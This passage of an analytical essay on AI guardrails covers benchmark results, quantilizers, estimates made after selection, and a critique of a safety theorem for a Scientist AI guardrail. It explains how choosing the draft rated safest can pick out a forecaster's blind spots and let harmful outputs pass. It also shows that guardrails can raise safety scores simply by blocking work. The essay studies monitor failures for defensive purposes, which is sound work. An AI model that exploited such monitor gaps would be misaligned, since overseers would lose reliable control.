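| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 → 72.2 | 88.1 → 88.2 | 20.4 → 33.0 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 → 74.5 | 85.7 → 77.3 | 28.3 → 21.2 |
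| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 → 78.3 | 89.8 → 85.2 | 27.5 → 26.0 |

On the digital tasks, the guardrail made all four models follow the safety rules better, but two of them completed noticeably less work. On the household tasks, only Gemini did better. The guardrail used about six times as many tokens per digital task and three times as many per household task. Optional predictions had little consistent effect. On the digital tasks, they improved rule-following for two models and worsened it for the other two.

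Zhao and colleagues also tested the predictions separately, asking seven models whether the current or a later action in a recorded task would break a safety rule. Because most actions were safe, a model could be fairly accurate overall and still miss many risky ones. Several models detected far fewer risks when they had to predict beyond the current action. Missed risks are the most important errors for a guardrail, because it lets those actions through.

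On the digital tasks, replacing the guardrail's explanations with irrelevant text raised Qwen's safety score by a further 3.5 points but lowered its task completion by 10.5 points. Fully inverting the predictions raised the safety score to 90.1 but reduced task completion to 13.7. An agent that gets little done has few chances to break a rule, so a guardrail can improve safety scores without predicting anything correctly. Running each action in a separate test environment first, which showed its immediate consequences directly, gave a safety score of 84.7, about the same as ordinary predictions, and agents still broke rules later in the task.

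This is good evidence that a guardrail's safety score can be a poor measure of its forecasts. It is weaker evidence about retrying, because the scores combine actions that passed at once with actions that passed after revision. The revised actions are also not independent tries, since the agent receives the guardrail's reason for blocking the previous one. In an example Zhao and colleagues use, an agent tries to publish a report containing private identifiers, and the guardrail's warning leads it to remove them, which makes the report safer. But if a forecaster flags a toxic by-product, the next draft might replace it with a safe one or with one for which the forecaster has no toxicity data, and either draft could pass.

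### Choosing at random among the better answers

A quantilizer, which Taylor proposed in *Quantilizers* (2016), limits the strength of selection directly. Its base distribution here is the distribution of drafts the oracle would write without selection. It ranks the drafts by predicted harm, keeps the fraction $q$ with the lowest, and picks one at random in proportion to its base probability. With $q = 10\%$, the oracle could write 1,000 drafts, keep the 100 with the lowest predicted harm and release one of them at random.

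Keeping the best tenth makes a draft at most ten times as likely as it was before. In general, if $\gamma(a)$ is the base probability of answer $a$, the quantilizer releases it with probability at most $\gamma(a)/q$. For any cost $C(a)$ that is never negative, it follows that

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{quantilizer}}[C] \le \frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_{\gamma}[C].$$

The proof doesn't use the forecasts, so the bound holds whatever mistakes the forecaster makes, including blind spots and illegible answers. Taylor also shows that no other rule with the same guarantee achieves a better average forecast. True harm can be negative, so $C$ has to stand for the harmful part alone, without credit for harm prevented.

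Suppose one draft in 100,000 would cause a disaster with 1,000 units of harm, and the forecaster wrongly rates every such draft as the safest available. Drafts sampled from the base distribution then cause an average of 0.01 units of harm through these disasters. A quantilizer with $q = 1\%$ raises this average to at most 1 unit. If the oracle instead writes a million drafts and releases the one with the lowest forecast harm, it will almost certainly write a disastrous draft and release it, so the expected harm is about 1,000 units.

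A shorter list would give the same protection, because choosing the draft with the lowest of 100 forecasts also makes any draft at most 100 times as likely. The advantage of a quantilizer is that the limit stays the same if someone later increases the number of drafts.

In the solvent example, where half the drafts are established processes and half are new catalysts, a quantilizer with a very long list of drafts gives these results:

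| Fraction kept | Chance of a new catalyst | Expected true harm | Limit guaranteed by the bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (no selection) | 50% | 2.00 | 2 |
| 50% | 12% | 1.24 | 4 |
| 10% | 34% | 1.69 | 20 |
| 5% | 59% | 2.17 | 40 |
| 1% | over 99% | 3.00 | 200 |

Mild selection works well because the forecasts contain useful information about most drafts, but stronger selection picks out the drafts with the largest forecast errors. The best fraction depends on the true harms, which the developers don't know. The bound is far too loose to help here because harm is common in the base distribution.

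The guarantee is therefore useful only if serious harm is very rare among the unselected drafts. Developers could try to make it rare by training the drafting model to imitate careful experts, but this helps little when experts have no useful answer. If an expert would propose the best new process once in a billion attempts, a quantilizer that makes each answer at most 100 times as likely would propose it at most once in 10 million.

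The usefulness requirement can weaken the guarantee too, because it is also a form of selection. If only one draft in 1,000 passes it and the quantilizer then keeps the best 1%, a draft can become 100,000 times as likely as before. The disaster that affected one draft in 100,000 could then happen almost every time. The developers would have to show that the useful drafts are safe, which is harder than showing that drafts in general are.

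A similar problem arises when harm requires several answers. If three answers together reveal how to make a weapon, and selection makes each one 100 times as likely, it can make the combination a million times as likely.

### A fresh estimate for the chosen answer

Selection doesn't bias an estimate that wasn't used to make the selection. Suppose the oracle picks a new catalyst with a predicted harm of −0.76, and a second forecaster with independent errors then assesses it. The second forecast will be 3 on average, which is correct.

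*Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) studies the same problem in experiments where a company tests several options and adopts the one with the best result. It distinguishes the error in the chosen option's estimate from regret, which is the loss from not having chosen the best option. A better estimate made after the choice reduces the error but not the regret. If the solvent company has already built its plant, it learns from the second forecast that the process does 3 units of harm, but people still suffer 2 units more than they would have with an established process.

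In ordinary experiments, researchers can get a fresh estimate by sample splitting, which means choosing an option with one part of the data and estimating its effect with the other. This leaves less data for the choice, so they are more likely to choose the wrong option. They can recover some accuracy by swapping the roles of the two parts and averaging the results, which is called cross-fitting.

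Berman and colleagues compared these and other methods in simulated experiments with two options and 20 to 100 participants. Cross-fitting gave the least biased estimates when the options were similar, but the uncorrected estimate did best when they were very different. To minimize regret, they recommend using all the data to make the choice. They also warn that correcting the bias makes an estimate more variable, sometimes so much that a company can no longer tell whether the winner is worth adopting.

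If the solvent company hasn't built anything yet, a fresh forecast can still improve its choice. Suppose the oracle goes through its 200 answers from the lowest forecast upward, gets a second, independent forecast for each, and releases the first answer whose second forecast is below 1.2. The chance of releasing a new catalyst falls from 99% to about 43%, and the expected harm from 2.98 to about 1.9. But the second forecast is also biased, because it was used to select the answer. When a new catalyst passes this check, its second forecast is about 2.5 units too low on average. To report the harm accurately, the company would need a third forecast that it doesn't use for choosing.

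Hu and Tang tested a similar procedure, in which a model chose a change to its instructions using half of the test items and kept it only if it also beat the current version on the other half. With 16 items in total, the final instructions were on average 1.6 percentage points worse than under the simple rule, although that difference could be due to chance. For the larger model on one task, they were 6.4 points worse, and all eight runs did worse. Splitting such a small set left too little information to identify the good changes.

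A fresh estimate helps much less if its errors resemble the original ones. If the two forecasters are equally noisy and their errors have correlation $\rho$, the second forecast for the selected answer is on average too low by $\rho$ times the original underestimate. The original forecast for the selected catalyst was about 3.8 units too low. With a correlation of 0.77, the average that *The Oracle's Fingerprint* found among three language models, the second forecast would still be about 2.9 units too low, so the forecast harm would be about 0.1 instead of 3.

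Splitting the data doesn't remove errors that come from a wrong model, as the treatment dose example showed. The most valuable fresh estimate would come from a different kind of evidence, such as a laboratory test of the by-product. A company can test a chemical process on a small scale before using it. Testing advice to a million savers is much harder, because a small trial can't reproduce what happens when all of them follow it.

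### The guardrail in the 2026 Scientist AI paper

Bengio and colleagues' 2026 paper proposes a threshold for Scientist AI and gives a mathematical argument for its safety. The threshold applies to the difference in the predicted log-odds of a designated harmful event $H$ between releasing an answer and abstaining,

$$\Delta = \left[\operatorname{logit} Q(H \mid \text{release}) - \operatorname{logit} Q(H \mid \text{abstain})\right]_+, \qquad \operatorname{logit} p = \ln \frac{p}{1-p},$$

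where $Q$ is the predictor. The brackets with a plus sign mean that a negative difference counts as zero. The system withholds the answer if $\Delta$ is at least $\alpha$, a limit the designers choose (unrelated to the $\alpha$ that defined the set of plausible theories).

Log-odds measure relative changes when the risk is small. Raising the chance of $H$ from 1% to 2% adds about 0.7 to the log-odds, and so does raising it from one in a million to two in a million. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the system would withhold an answer that did either.

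A second limit, $A_{\text{safe}}$, applies to everything the system releases over its whole deployment. Bengio and colleagues call a predictor dangerous if deploying it behind the guardrail would raise the log-odds of $H$ by more than $A_{\text{safe}}$ compared with a system that always abstains. They measure this increase with the exact Bayesian posterior, not the predictor's own forecasts.

Their main theorem limits the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor. Training starts from random settings, so many different predictors could result. Bengio and colleagues sort these into bands according to how far their answers are from the exact posterior overall. Let $R_{\text{shell}}$ be the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training, and let $C_{\text{bad}}$ be the most by which training can multiply the share in a band. Then at every stage of training,

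$$P(\text{the predictor is dangerous}) \le C_{\text{bad}}\, R_{\text{shell}}.$$

For example, if one predictor in a trillion is dangerous and training can multiply that share by at most 1,000, the chance that training selects a dangerous predictor is at most one in a billion. The proof only adds up the bands, so the argument depends on whether the dangerous share and the multiplier are both small.

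Bengio and colleagues argue that $R_{\text{shell}}$ is small because the harms they have in mind require many coordinated mistakes. In their example of the mental-health chatbot, the harm takes 100 critical turns with each of 100 users, so the guardrail would have to misjudge 10,000 replies, all in the dangerous direction. If 1% of predictors in a band make any one of these mistakes, and the mistakes are independent, the share that makes all of them is

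$$0.01^{10{,}000} = 10^{-20{,}000}.$$

They offer this figure only as an illustration, and the theorem doesn't assume independence. They expect $C_{\text{bad}}$ to be small because training never rewards a predictor for the effects of its answers, and so doesn't directly favour dangerous predictors. They acknowledge that nobody can calculate either quantity in practice. A search that found many dangerous predictors in one band would refute the claim that they are rare, but finding none would not prove it.

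### Whether choosing the safest draft coordinates the mistakes

The theorem covers a system that either releases a prediction or withholds it, but in the paper the surrounding software may also prefer the safest of several candidates. Bengio and colleagues do not analyse how this preference interacts with the honest, uncoordinated mistakes that their safety argument excludes. The following calculation extends their chatbot example and is not their own.

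Suppose the chatbot writes several different replies at every critical turn and sends the one with the lowest predicted harm. Each reply would make the user a little more vulnerable, and the predictor misjudges each one as safe with an independent chance of 1%. Its mistakes are scattered at random. But at every turn, the software will pick a misjudged reply if there is one, so it needs only one mistake among all the replies for that turn:

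| Replies per turn | Chance of a misjudged reply at a given turn | Chance of one at all 10,000 turns |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | $10^{-20{,}000}$ |
| 3 | 3% | about $10^{-15{,}000}$ |
| 100 | 63% | about $10^{-2{,}000}$ |
| 500 | 99.3% | about $10^{-29}$ |
| 1,000 | 99.996% | 65% |

With 1,000 replies per turn, most predictors with scattered mistakes would let the whole harmful sequence through. The theorem would still be true if "dangerous" referred to this larger system, but $R_{\text{shell}}$ would be about 0.65, so the bound would be useless.

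This is close to a worst case. In practice many of the replies would be harmless, and a misjudged harmful reply would have to score lower than all of them. As in the solvent example, that is likely only if the forecasts for the harmful replies are much noisier.

The result also depends on the kind of harm. The selected mistakes all make answers look safer than they are, which is enough to produce a harm that builds up from separate events, such as pollution from many factories. But an event such as an AI system escaping human control might need a particular series of steps, and random mistakes about unrelated answers would rarely supply it. The steps could still fit together if something else connected the answers, such as a user with a harmful goal or a drafting model trained to pursue one.

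Bengio and colleagues could reply that they meant a much narrower choice. Their main example concerns forecasts that change what they predict, so several forecasts might each come true if published. The system may then publish the one that leads to the least harm. There would usually be only a few such forecasts, and with three candidates the chance in the table is still negligible.

They could add that scattered mistakes are an accuracy problem, which their design handles with conservative margins and abstention. These would help, but the margin has to cover the worst error in a thousand forecasts instead of a typical one.

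Their best reply is that their separate condition on the whole sequence of releases already covers this, because designers must check or assume that the total stays within $A_{\text{safe}}$ for the particular way they use the system. Choosing among a thousand drafts is a different use, so the designers would have to repeat the check. I think this reply defends the theorem but leaves an oracle that follows the harm-minimizing rule without a guarantee. The oracle's developers could at least adapt the test that Bengio and colleagues propose for finding dangerous predictors, by running it on the complete system with as many drafts per question as they intend to use.
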